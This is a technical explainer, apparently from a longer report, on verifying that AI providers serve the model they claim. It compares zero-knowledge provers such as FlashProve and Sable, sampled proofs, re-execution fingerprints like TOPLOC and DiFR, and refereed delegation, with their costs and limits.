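### From the fingerprint to the check

A provider and its customer would use FlashProve as follows:

1. *Commit.* The provider encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them, which takes about 39 minutes on one H100. It keeps a file of about 2.15 gigabytes for later proofs, and each customer downloads about 6.5 megabytes once.
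2. *Serve.* The provider's ordinary software answers the prompt immediately, and the provider stores the text.
3. *Prove.* Later, separate hardware runs an integer version of the model on the stored text, records the intermediate values and proves a batch of requests together. Each request gets its own proof of 18.78 megabytes.
4. *Check.* The customer checks the proof on an ordinary processor, without a GPU or the weights. This takes about 17 seconds on 24 threads or 21 seconds on one.

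FlashProve mostly uses familiar techniques. According to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), each run needs about 2,000 sumchecks. Lookup tables handle the non-linear steps, and the commitments use hash functions, which should withstand quantum computers better than elliptic curves. The drawback is that a FlashProve proof is about 100 times as large as zkLLM's 188 kilobytes, and about 4,600 times as large as the text it covers.

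The customer gets the reply without waiting for the proof, but doesn't find out about tampering until the proof arrives. By then, the customer may have acted on a malicious reply, or the reply may have leaked a secret.

### Proving only the experts that ran

In each of Maverick's mixture-of-experts layers, a router sends each token to one of 128 experts, and one shared expert processes every token. FlashProve's witness covers only the experts that ran, so the prover's work grows with the roughly 17 billion parameters that each token uses. Covering every expert for every token would involve all 400 billion parameters, roughly 24 times as many.

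Leaving out the unused experts could let a provider cheat, for example by sending every token to the same expert and keeping only that one in memory. The proof therefore has to show that the router picked the right expert under the committed weights. It must also keep the choice hidden, because the choice depends on the secret weights and could reveal information about them. FlashProve treats the chosen expert's identity as another hidden intermediate value.

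This saves computation but not storage, since the prover must have every expert available in case the router picks it. The weights take up 232 gigabytes and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so FlashProve keeps the weights in the host machine's main memory and moves them through the GPU a segment at a time. Pogorelec (2026) says in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that this takes about 290 gigabytes of host memory, while Solberg says 260.

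### What batching saves

The researchers tested FlashProve on one H100 with 24 processor cores. They converted a third party's 4-bit version of Maverick's weights to an integer model and gave each request a window of 1,024 tokens. The figures for one and 24 requests come from 智东西's account. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the speed for 64 requests, and the times in the last row are calculated from that speed.

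| Requests in the batch | Time for the batch | GPU time per request | Window tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 s | 58 s | 17.6 |
| 24 | 223 s | 9.3 s | 110 |
| 64 | About 531 s | 8.3 s | 123 |

All the requests in a batch share the queries that check the weight commitment, and the GPU can work on several requests at once. The first two rows fit about 51 seconds of fixed work per batch plus 7 seconds per request, which predicts 510 seconds for 64 requests, close to the actual time. At that rate, even a very large batch would reach only about 143 tokens per second. Most of the saving comes with the first 24 requests, and Razzaq notes that batches of 64 are unreliable on an 80-gigabyte card.

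An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Maverick. FlashProve proves 110 tokens per second, so it needs about 9 seconds for the same number, more than 5,000 times faster. Some of the difference is due to VerInf running on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. The improvement for the verifier is just as large. VerInf's proof was 93.6 gigabytes, and checking it took 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores.

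The speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the window, including the prompt. By default, a proof checks only the first output token, so a batch of 24 requests checks 24 output tokens in 223 seconds. In a separate test, checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to the proving time, because FlashProve, like DeepProve, runs the model over the whole finished text anyway. That test checked about 39 reply tokens per second. At that speed, proving the million-token search for vulnerabilities would take about seven hours on one H100, if FlashProve could handle a text that long.

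### What is 70 to 95 times slower than what?

Constantin and others report that proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, but their baseline counts only the GPU time for prefill, the processing of the prompt. They measured it by running an 8-bit floating-point version of Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Proving 24 requests took about 72 times as much GPU time as prefilling them, and the ratio was about 94 at the highest load tested.

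A factor of 72 implies that prefill for the 24 requests took about 3.1 GPU-seconds, compared with 223 for the proofs. At the highest load, prefill took only about 2.4 GPU-seconds, which raised the factor to 94, because vLLM uses its GPUs more efficiently when it is busy. A large provider's servers are usually busy, so 94 is probably the better estimate for such a provider.

But most customers want more than one token, and the baseline leaves out the GPU time for decoding the rest of the reply. If a full request took five times as much GPU time as prefill alone, the factor of 72 would fall to about 14, even though the proof would take just as much GPU time as before. The 9.3 GPU-seconds per request is therefore a more reliable figure for a provider's budget.

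### An honest reply can fail the check

FlashProve proves what the integer model would output, but the provider normally serves a floating-point model. In one of Anthropic's examples, the served model outputs a boiling time of 7 minutes and the integer model outputs 8. An honest provider can't prove the 7-minute answer, and the customer can't immediately tell whether the difference comes from rounding or tampering. FlashProve's completeness guarantee applies to the integer model, so it doesn't protect an honest provider that serves the floating-point one.

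Such disagreements are common. Solberg notes that on two sets of text from Wikipedia, the integer model's most likely next token differed from the original 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. The test that checked every reply token covered about 363 tokens per request. At those rates, an honest reply of that length would contain 25 to 34 mismatches. The true number may be lower, because a model tends to predict its own text better than an encyclopedia article.

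For this reason, the option to check every token doesn't require each one to be the model's top choice. This looser test lets more honest replies pass, but it also accepts some tokens that the committed model wouldn't have chosen. The default test is stricter but checks only the first token, so a provider could generate that token with the advertised model and the rest with a cheaper one, and the proof would still be valid.

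Many services also sample each token at random according to the model's probabilities, rather than always picking the most likely one, so that replies vary. FlashProve doesn't check whether the provider sampled correctly. It also doesn't detect when the provider cuts a reply short, because the remaining text verifies as a shorter reply. The 1,024-token window is a more obvious restriction, because frontier models accept hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens.

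*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is by a separate author and proposes another kind of proof. Its main objection to FlashProve and similar systems is that the model they prove differs from the model being served.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve, and its design choices can be hard for people to audit. According to Constantin, this is why the team stated the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. By 杨's count, Lean makes up about 95% of the repository, or close to 400 megabytes.

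The Lean proofs establish that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The repository also contains a slow verifier written in Lean, and a theorem shows that this verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness guarantee. Customers would normally use a faster verifier written in C++. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always will. A customer who doubts the C++ verifier can run the Lean one instead.

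People still have to check that the Lean theorems express the intended guarantees. Pogorelec explains that the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and that the team doesn't promise that the three match. The release includes an interactive tool to help people read the Lean statements.

No formal proof covers the prover's code. A bug there poses little risk to the customer, because it can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim. The provider faces more risk, since a bug such as poor random number generation could let proofs leak information about the weights and still pass every check. AI wrote the GPU and processor code from the Lean description, and the provider has to rely on testing and manual review to find such a bug.

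The Lean proof of zero knowledge also covers only requests that the prover handles one at a time, while FlashProve gets most of its speed from batches. Until someone extends the theorem to batches, a provider that wanted the proved guarantee for its weights would have to use 58 GPU-seconds per request instead of 9.3, raising the overhead from 72 to about 450 times prefill.

### Which limits would be expensive to remove?

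Checking every token under the looser test adds no measurable time. Checking the sampling would probably add little too, since in Solberg's own prover it made no measurable difference.

The commitment must eventually be replaced, but this takes little work. Each batch reveals a few entries of the encoded weights, and the random numbers that disguise them protect only a limited number of entries. According to Solberg, one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is the 16 million requests that Razzaq and Pogorelec report. One GPU would take almost five years to prove that many, but 1,000 GPUs would take about 43 hours. The provider would then spend another 39 minutes on a new commitment, or 3.4 milliseconds per batch. Customers would have to download the new commitment and would need assurance that it fixes the same weights.

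If the customer had to check the proof before using the reply, the provider could prove each request alone, but this would take six times the GPU time and the customer would still wait about 75 seconds. Batching requests would use less GPU time but lengthen the wait to four minutes.

Longer texts take more work to prove per token, as well as in total. Attention work grows with the square of the text's length, so a text 128 times as long can require over 16,000 times as much. In Solberg's prover, attention accounts for about half the work at 16,384 tokens. If the rest of the work per token stayed the same, proving each token of a 131,072-token text would take about 4.5 times as much work as at 16,384 tokens. The overhead factor might rise less, because long texts also slow ordinary serving.

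A provider could close the gap between the served and proved models by serving the integer model itself. It would then need fast serving software for that model and would have to accept any loss of quality. The size of that loss is unknown because FlashProve measured how often the next token changes but didn't test the integer model on tasks such as exam questions. Alternatively, the provider could prove the floating-point computation exactly. The prover would then have to account for every rounding step in the order the GPU performed it, and that order can change with the number of requests in the batch.

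## Sable and the price of an exact proof

A FlashProve proof describes an integer model, but customers usually get their replies from a floating-point one. Sable, the prover that Solberg published in November 2026, removes this mismatch by requiring the provider to serve the integer model itself. Its proof covers every token of the reply, bit for bit, including the random choice of each token, which uses a seed that depends partly on a number from the customer. The proof also covers the rule for when to stop, so a provider that cuts a reply short has no valid proof for it. The customer has to see the whole prompt, including any system prompt (the instructions a provider adds before the customer's text), which many providers keep secret.

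### Why the same prompt can give different replies

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which they are added can change the sum. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Higher precision shrinks these differences but doesn't guarantee that they disappear, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes.

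A language model's matrix products consist of long sums, and a GPU may split each sum among several cores. The GPU splits the sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change how the results are rounded, so a customer's reply can depend on how many other people are using the server. People often blame the varying order in which the cores finish, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that repeating one matrix product 1,000 times on the same data gives identical bits every time.

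Thinking Machines sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and the replies diverged further after that.

A claim of the form y = F(W, x, r) omits the batch size, GPU type and software version. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calls the outputs of common serving programs deterministic but non-invariant. The same setup always gives the same reply, but the customer doesn't know the setup.

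A provider could keep floating-point numbers and fix the order of every sum. When Thinking Machines made the order independent of the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical, but a test workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the results still differ between GPU designs.

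Whole numbers avoid the problem, because their sum is the same in any order.

### An exact model and a small field

In Sable's integer model, the weights and the inputs to almost every matrix product are whole numbers from −127 to 127. Every rounding follows a fixed rule, and lookup tables replace functions such as the exponential.

The proof works modulo a prime p of about 2.1 billion. A field this small makes the prover fast, but an equation can hold modulo a prime but be false for ordinary integers. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 60 = 19. The prover therefore has to show that every value is too small to cause such a false match. The longest sums in the ordinary matrix products have 2¹⁵ terms of at most 127² each, so they total at most about 529 million, which is safely below p.

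The lookup argument has a similar weakness. If a cheating prover used an invalid value a exactly p times, the fractions for that value would add up to p/(X + a), which is zero modulo p, and the check would miss the forgery. The proof for a text of 16,384 tokens contains 720 billion lookups, over 300 times p, so Sable splits them into 726 groups of fewer than p lookups each.

An honest provider could still be unable to produce an output, because the integer model doesn't define one if certain values leave their permitted range. Solberg looked for such cases in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 sequences meant to trigger them, and found none, but an attacker who knows the weights might still find one.

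### One proof, several overhead factors

The main test ran Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32.5 billion parameters, on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. Each sequence had a long prompt and a 16-token reply.

| Text proved | Proving time | Factor over the integer serving engine | Proof size | Checking time on one CPU core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 50 | 135 MiB | 19 s |
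| Four sequences of 4,096 tokens | 253 s | 45 | 239 MiB | 27 s |
| One sequence of 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 41 | 346 MiB | 40 s |

The factors compare proving to serving the integer model on an engine that Solberg wrote. A provider deciding whether to adopt Sable would compare it with its current engine, which probably runs an 8-bit floating-point (FP8) version of the model. The first two rows below are Solberg's comparisons, and the last two follow from his timings. All four concern the same 92.5-second proof.

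| Plain task | Time | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|
| Read the prompt and write 16 tokens, integer engine | 1.86 s | 50 |
| The same, FP8 engine | About 1.06 s | About 90 |
| Read the prompt only, FP8 engine | 0.46 s | About 200 |
| Read 3,584 tokens and write 512, integer engine | About 20 s | About 5 |

The FP8 engine is faster because it processes the prompt in 0.46 seconds instead of 1.30. Both engines generate text at about the same speed. The third row uses the kind of baseline from which FlashProve's factors of 72 to 94 were calculated. The fourth row has the same total text length, so proving takes about as long, but the model generates more of the text one token at a time.

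The factor of 5 is misleading for a busy provider, because a GPU generating text for one customer at a time is mostly idle. When the FP8 engine served 32 customers at once, with 4,096-token prompts and 512-token replies, each request took about 1.4 seconds of GPU time. Proving a text of that length as part of a four-sequence proof would take about 71 seconds, or roughly 50 times as much. This ratio is close to the published factor only because the plain run is faster and the proof takes less GPU time, and the two differences roughly cancel out.

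A slow baseline can also make a prover look good. Sable's lowest factor, 17, is for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts. The integer engine takes 201 milliseconds per generated token on that model, about five times as long as on Qwen3-32B, which uses about ten times as many parameters per token. With prompt reading alone as the baseline, the factor for Qwen3-30B-A3B is 41.

### Batches help and long texts hurt

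Proving four sequences together takes 2.74 times as long as proving one, which cuts the time per token from 22.6 to 15.4 milliseconds. As in other batched proofs, the sequences share the work on the weights. That work makes up more of the proof for the mixture of experts, so proving four sequences takes only 2.15 times as long as proving one.

One sequence of 16,384 tokens has as many tokens as those four sequences combined but takes 1.57 times as long to prove. In attention, the model scores each token against itself and every earlier one. The long sequence therefore has 134 million pairs per head, compared with 34 million for the four shorter ones combined. Each pair needs its own lookup and committed value. With 40 heads in each of 64 layers, the long sequence has 344 billion pairs, which account for nearly half of its lookups.

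The long text takes more time to prove, but the overhead factor falls from 45 to 41 because the integer engine slows by a larger proportion, from 5.6 seconds to 9.6. A provider therefore can't judge proving time from the factor alone.

Memory sets a firmer limit. The witness for the long text has about 600 billion numbers, too many for the GPU or the host machine, so Sable works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes values it has no room to store. Even so, a single text of 32,768 tokens needed more than the GPU's 96 gigabytes, as did a batch of eight 4,096-token sequences. Models in which most layers attend only to recent tokens would avoid most of the token pairs.

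Faster software could shorten proving times somewhat. Solberg predicted from the chip's published specifications that the shortest proof would take 38 seconds and the proof for the 16,384-token text would take 254. They actually took 2.5 and 1.6 times as long, partly because small steps leave the GPU idle.

### What the customer loses in accuracy

None of these factors shows that the integer model is worse than the original. The table compares it with the original 16-bit model and gives the figures for an FP8 version in brackets. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

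| Model | Perplexity above the original | Same most likely next token | MMLU, original and integer | GSM8K, original and integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.3% (FP8: 0.7%) | 86.3% (95.5%) | 83.2%, 81.8% | 88.6%, 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.6% (0.5%) | 82.4% (94.8%) | 81.8%, 80.4% | 93.9%, 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.9% (0.3%) | 88.7% (95.9%) | 79.6%, 78.0% | 92.7%, 91.4% |

Because the customer receives the integer model's reply, the disagreements over the next token don't cause honest replies to fail the check, although they can with FlashProve. But they show how much the served model differs from the one that people downloaded and tested.

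For Qwen2.5-32B, a loss of 1.4 points on MMLU means about 8% more wrong answers. FP8 never lost more than 0.3 points on MMLU or 0.5 on GSM8K. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B solved only about eight fewer GSM8K problems, which could be chance.

Rounding can also change how a model behaves. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers in a rambling, step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. Answers in that style were wrong more often in every version of the model, and Solberg attributes most of the integer version's drop in GSM8K accuracy to the switch. He prompted the model with a plain list of worked examples rather than the chat format customers would normally use, so the effect might be smaller in practice.

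zkLLM's integer model raised perplexity by only about 0.1%, probably because its much larger field leaves room for more precise numbers. Sable's small field makes the proof faster but limits how large, and therefore how precise, the numbers can be.

### What the provider loses in serving speed

For a single customer, the integer engine generates Qwen2.5-32B's replies slightly faster than the FP8 engine, at 27.5 tokens per second compared with 25.3. With 32 customers, it generates replies at 79% of the FP8 engine's speed and takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. Overall, it produces 213 tokens per second, compared with 366 for the FP8 engine, so a provider would need about 1.7 times as many GPUs for the same traffic. Better-tuned software would probably narrow the gap.

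On these figures, the integer engine uses about one extra GPU-second on every request, whether or not anyone wants a proof. A proof takes about 71 GPU-seconds. If customers asked for proofs of fewer than one request in 70, the provider would use more GPU time on the slower serving than on proving.

Song proposes to avoid both losses by leaving the serving software unchanged. FlashProve-Next proves that each operation of the floating-point model satisfies a local rounding rule. In tests on five models, none of 1.85 million blocks of honest matrix-product results failed the check. Such rules have to allow for the differences that batch size causes, so they can't specify one exact result as Sable does.

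### Buying back precision

To find which steps lose accuracy, Solberg made the steps of Qwen2.5-32B's integer model more precise one at a time. Computing softmax in floating-point arithmetic didn't help. Storing attention's queries and keys in 12 bits instead of 8 cut the perplexity gap from 8.3% to 5.1% and raised agreement on the next token from 86.3% to 88.6%.

The extra four bits would enlarge the scores, which are the most numerous values in the proof. Each score is a sum of products of queries and keys, so it could reach 2³⁰, far beyond the 2²³ entries in the table of exponentials. The prover would have to round every score before looking it up, which takes additional lookups and committed values for every pair of tokens. Solberg estimates that this would increase proving time by 30% at 4,096 tokens (from 92.5 to about 120 seconds) and by 68% at 16,384 tokens (from 398 to about 670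 seconds).

Where extra bits help most also depends on the model. Using 12-bit queries and keys removed the whole remaining gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B but only 21% of the gap for Qwen3-32B, where adding one bit to the input of another matrix product removed 46%.

Adjusting the query and key scales can improve a model's results without changing the proof's size or the computation it requires. A score's scale depends on the product of the query and key scales, so a designer can make one finer and the other coarser. The first version gave the keys in most Qwen3 layers only about 2 useful bits out of 8. A better balance removed 23% of the perplexity gap for Qwen3-32B and 53% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and added 2.6 and 3.0 points on MMLU, respectively. Solberg didn't apply this change to Qwen2.5-32B, so that model's 8.3% gap may not be the smallest possible with the same proof.

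### Sable, FlashProve and zkLLM on one scale

Solberg compares provers by dividing proving time by the number of parameters and tokens. For a mixture of experts, he counts only the parameters each token uses. The results are in picoseconds, or trillionths of a second.

| Prover | Parameters used per token | Tokens | GPU | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13.0 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 30.2 |
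| FlashProve | 16.2 billion | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 0.56 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 to 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.48–0.75 |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion | 4,096 to 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 3.36–6.27 |

Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM for Qwen2.5-32B, partly because its GPU has 3.5 times as many general-purpose cores as the A100 and a higher clock speed. If speed were proportional to the number of cores alone, Sable would still be 11 to 18 times faster after adjusting for the difference.

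FlashProve and Sable look about equal for Qwen2.5-32B, but they prove different things. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only one output token per request, on short texts where attention takes little time. Sable checks the whole reply and handles texts 16 times as long.

The scale is also crude. Sable's own results differ 13-fold, from 0.48 to 6.27, between two models on the same GPU. Dividing by the 3.3 billion parameters that each token uses makes Sable look slow on the mixture of experts, because the prover has to commit to all 30.5 billion weights and attention doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of experts used. FlashProve gets a much lower figure for its mixture of experts, which suggests that it handles such models more efficiently, although Maverick's larger experts and the shorter texts also help. Dividing by parameter count also favours large models,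 since proving time grows more slowly than the count. Even so, model size can't plausibly explain the whole gap between zkLLM and the two newer provers.

### Who can use a proof that reveals the weights?

Across the three models, Sable's proofs take up 106 to 477 MiB, and checking one takes 19 to 56 seconds on a single CPU core. Most of that time is Python overhead, and Solberg expects a fully compiled verifier to need only a few seconds. The proof size is harder to reduce. A 4,096-token text takes up about 16 kilobytes, so its proof is more than 8,000 times as large.

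Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge. The commitment encodes each block of weights as twice as many numbers, and any half of them are enough to recover the rest. Every proof reveals some of these numbers at random positions, and after about 19,000 proofs a customer would have enough to reconstruct the entire model. A company that wants to keep its weights secret therefore can't use Sable in this form. Anyone who checks a proof also sees the prompts in the batch, so a provider can't combine requests from different customers to save time.

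Solberg plans to wrap each proof in a second, much shorter one, which would show that the verifier accepts the first and would hide the weights. He estimates that the first layer of wrapping would add about 10% to proving time. So far he has built only the part that handles hashing.

For now, Sable suits auditors of open-weight models. These auditors can download the weights and compute the weight commitment themselves, so they don't have to trust the provider to name the right model. Because the integer model always gives the same result, an auditor with the same GPU could instead run the finished text through it in about 1.3 seconds and compare every token. The proof takes the provider 92.5 seconds to produce, so it is mainly worth producing when the verifier has no such GPU, or when many people need to check the same reply.

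## Cheaper checks by sampling, re-execution and trusted hardware

A proof like Sable's is expensive because it covers every step of the computation and the verifier can check it without a GPU. The honest provider can pay far less if the verifier settles for checking only a random part of the computation, doing its own rerun of the model, or trusting the chip maker.

### Checking one path through the model

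In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri and colleagues replace the full proof with a spot check on the *trace*, the list of all the values that the model computes on the way to its output. The provider has already published a commitment to the weights. Each query then works as follows:

1. The provider runs the model as usual, commits to the trace with a hash tree, and sends this commitment with the output.
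2. The verifier sends a random number. It determines a path back through the model, starting at one value in the output layer, moving to one of the values that feed into it, and so on to the input.
3. For each value on the path, the provider reveals all the values that feed into it and the weights that combine them.
4. The verifier recomputes each value on the path and compares it with the one in the trace.

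For example, a value with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 4 and 1 should be 2×4 + 3×1 = 11, ignoring the non-linear step. A trace that lists 12 fails the check.

Checking values picked at random from the trace would work less well. Anchuri and colleagues found that two models often compute nearly the same values in their early layers, so a check there would usually pass even if the provider had swapped the model. A path always includes the late layers, and it connects the output to the customer's input.

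The honest provider does almost no extra computation. For Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while producing a zkLLM proof on the same machine took 388 seconds. The commitment was about 67,000 times faster, but the trace covered only 64 tokens, and the ratio would be smaller if zkLLM's run covered a longer text. Verification took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. The proof is larger than zkLLM's, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes, and about half of it consists of weights and the hashes that authenticate them.

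### What a random path can miss

The drawback is much weaker soundness. The main guarantee covers only a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's real trace. It assumes that models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different traces, and that a random path will reveal the difference. The chance that a substituted model passes is at most the sum of the chances that each assumption fails.

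Anchuri and colleagues tested these assumptions on real models but couldn't prove them. They compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version, whose weights differ by only about 5%. On 25 short texts, the average discrepancy grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. The verifier has to set its tolerance below such discrepancies but high enough that floating-point rounding doesn't make honest providers fail.

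The researchers also tried to forge traces for Llama-2-7B. In about 3.5 million path checks, the smallest average discrepancy was 0.373, so none came close to passing. This is encouraging, but it only shows that the attacks they tried don't work. A path visits one value per layer, so in a layer with 4,096 values it has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of including any particular one. Finding a single false value 99% of the time would take almost 19,000 paths, which would reveal most of the provider's weights. Anchuri and colleagues leave full soundness for language models as an open problem.

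Even one path reveals some weights, so the current protocol doesn't suit a provider that wants to keep them secret. It works best for a provider that answers many queries and faces a penalty if anyone catches it cheating. Regularly swapping models would be too risky for such a provider, even if each check might miss the swap.

### FlashProve-Next and 105 samples

Song combines sampling with cryptographic proofs in FlashProve-Next, which hides the weights. The provider commits to the weights once, then serves the customer with its ordinary floating-point software, while added code records the inputs and outputs of each matrix product and attention step. After replying, the provider commits to these records. A hash selects random blocks of the computation, and the provider proves that each selected block follows its rounding rule.

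The hash picks blocks from three pools: the work on the prompt, the work on the reply, and the choice of each token. It is more likely to pick blocks that take more computation. The pools are separate because a long prompt can account for most of the computation. If there were only one pool, a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a reply of 500 would leave only about 5% of it concerning the reply.

Suppose half the work in one pool is bad. One random sample misses it with probability 1/2, and 105 samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A cheating provider could change some detail and draw new samples, so the protocol has to allow for many attempts. With 2⁶⁴ attempts, the probability that any succeeds is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in two trillion. Song's target is 2⁻⁴⁰ for all errors together, which leaves another 2⁻⁴¹ for flaws elsewhere in the proof. The three pools need 315 samples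 in total, however large the model is.

Fewer samples are enough if someone else supplies the randomness after the provider has committed to its records. Song then allows for 2³⁰ attempts and accepts an error of 2⁻²⁰, which requires 51 samples per pool.

At the default settings, an accepted proof shows only that less than half of the work in each pool was bad. It gives no assurance about smaller deviations. Song chose one half because the common ways of saving money affect nearly all of the work. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, substituting a smaller model or compressing the weights made all of the work count as bad under the protocol's accounting rule. A stricter threshold requires more samples, and proving time grows roughly in proportion:

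| Share of bad work that the proof rules out | Samples per pool | Proving time relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 105 | 1 |
| 30% or more | 205 | 1.95 |
| 20% or more | 327 | 3.1 |
| 10% or more | 691 | 6.6 |

### Why the sampled proof is still slow

Proving only a few hundred blocks still took 450 GPU-seconds for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with just 0.6 billion parameters. Including preparation, the prover needed about 103 times as long as the model took to write the reply. That proof used 51 samples per pool. With 105 samples per pool, an earlier version of the prover took 3,878 seconds on a smaller GPU for a text of 152 tokens. By comparison, Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove every step of a model with over 50 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B.

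Sampling reduces the number of blocks FlashProve-Next checks, but each one takes much more work. The method has to account for floating-point rounding, which an integer model avoids. It also hides which blocks it checks, because their positions could reveal the model's architecture. Every sampled attention block therefore has to take up as much room in the proof as one that attends to the whole text. Since the number of samples is fixed, the method might compare better on very large models, but Song hasn't yet produced a proof with the full number of samples for a model that large.

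Song describes a simpler system by Lim and Yong that proved 5 of 163 blocks of Llama-2-70B in 1,259 seconds. The system proves an integer version of the model and doesn't hide the weights. Only three of those five blocks are drawn at random from within the model, so if half of the model's blocks were bad, the draw would miss them all about one time in eight.

FlashProve-Next also adds work during serving. With PyTorch's default settings, an honest provider would often fail the check because the software rounds some partial sums too coarsely. In some matrix products of Qwen3-0.6B, 2,268 of 3,024 rows fell outside the permitted error. Changing the settings reduced throughput by 1.2 to 2.7%. The protocol's rule for choosing tokens reduced generation speed by 3.8 to 7.2%. Recording the computation on a 4-billion-parameter model slowed generation by 1 to 13%, with the largest losses on long prompts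 and big batches.

### Rerunning a finished reply

If the verifier has the weights, the provider doesn't need to prove anything, because the verifier can run the model and compare the results. This takes much less work than generating the reply, because the verifier, like DeepProve's prover, can process the prompt and finished reply in a single prefill pass instead of generating one token at a time.

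*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in practice, prefill processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding, which implies that each check takes 20 to 33% as much GPU time as the original reply. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) puts the time for a check at only about 1% of the original generation time. The saving depends on how efficiently the provider generated the reply, and the *DiFR* figure is probably more realistic for a provider with full batches.

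The verifier also has to decide which differences to accept, because its GPU may round differently from the provider's. In one approach, *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider sends a fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's final hidden layer, encoded in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier reruns the text through the model and checks that its own values are close enough to the provider's. The fingerprint for a 512-token reply takes about 4 kilobytes, compared with nearly 19 megabytes for a FlashProve proof.

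In its tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold for all models misses subtler changes, such as compressed weights. Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, shrinks the internal values by multiplying them by a random matrix. It can detect a model with 4-bit weights from two output tokens and needs 25 to 75% less data than earlier methods.

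A more basic limit is that fingerprints of this kind show only that the provider ran the model on the text. The provider can compute a valid fingerprint for text from any source, so the model may not have written it.

### Using the reply as its own evidence

Karvonen and colleagues' other method, Token-DiFR, does check how the provider chose each token, and it requires no fingerprint. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the one with the highest total. The provider and verifier agree on a random seed, so the verifier can add the same random numbers, and any disagreement must come from the scores.

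Suppose the verifier's totals are 9.4 for "Paris" and 9.3 for "Lyon", and the provider returned "Lyon". Rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.1. If the provider had returned a token with a total of 5.0, the gap of 4.4 would be much harder to explain. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest providers.

More than 98% of tokens match exactly when the provider is honest. With 300 tokens, the test gives a randomly chosen batch of replies from a model with 4-bit weights a more suspicious score than a random batch from the original over 99.9% of the time. Smaller changes take more tokens to detect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a slight change in the randomness setting was hard to detect when honest providers could use different GPUs, because the verifier then had to accept a wider range of scores.

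The provider does no extra computation. An honest provider has a small chance of failing the check, which depends on the verifier's threshold. To set the threshold well, the verifier needs examples from trusted hardware that cover every setup it considers acceptable.

### Who can hold the weights?

For all of these checks, the verifier must have the weights and see the full prompt. Anyone can do this for an open-weight model. For a closed model, the provider would have to give its weights to an auditor, and the customer would have to trust the auditor instead of checking the reply. Song rejects re-execution for closed models for this reason.

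Someone also has to pay the verifier and make sure it does the work. Wang and colleagues point out that providers are honest most of the time, so a verifier can save money by approving every reply without running the model. To prevent this, VeriLLM requires verifiers to commit to the internal values they computed and then reveal some of them at random positions. A verifier whose values contradict its verdict loses a deposit. The design needs only one honest verifier. The same GPUs serve customers and check other providers' work, and their operators often can't tell which job they are running.

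*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a real project that used TOPLOC while training a reasoning model with computers the organizers didn't control. These computers generated training text, which verifiers could check up to 100 times faster than the computers generated it. Verifiers could save more time by checking only random batches, because the choice of batches was unpredictable. The computers received rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work.

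### Two providers and a referee

A verifier that can't run the model can pay two providers to run it and accept the answer if their results match. If the results differ, a referee uses a binary search, as in the 2018 debate protocol, to find the first step at which the two computations diverge, and recomputes only that step. This arrangement, called *refereed delegation*, gives the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest.

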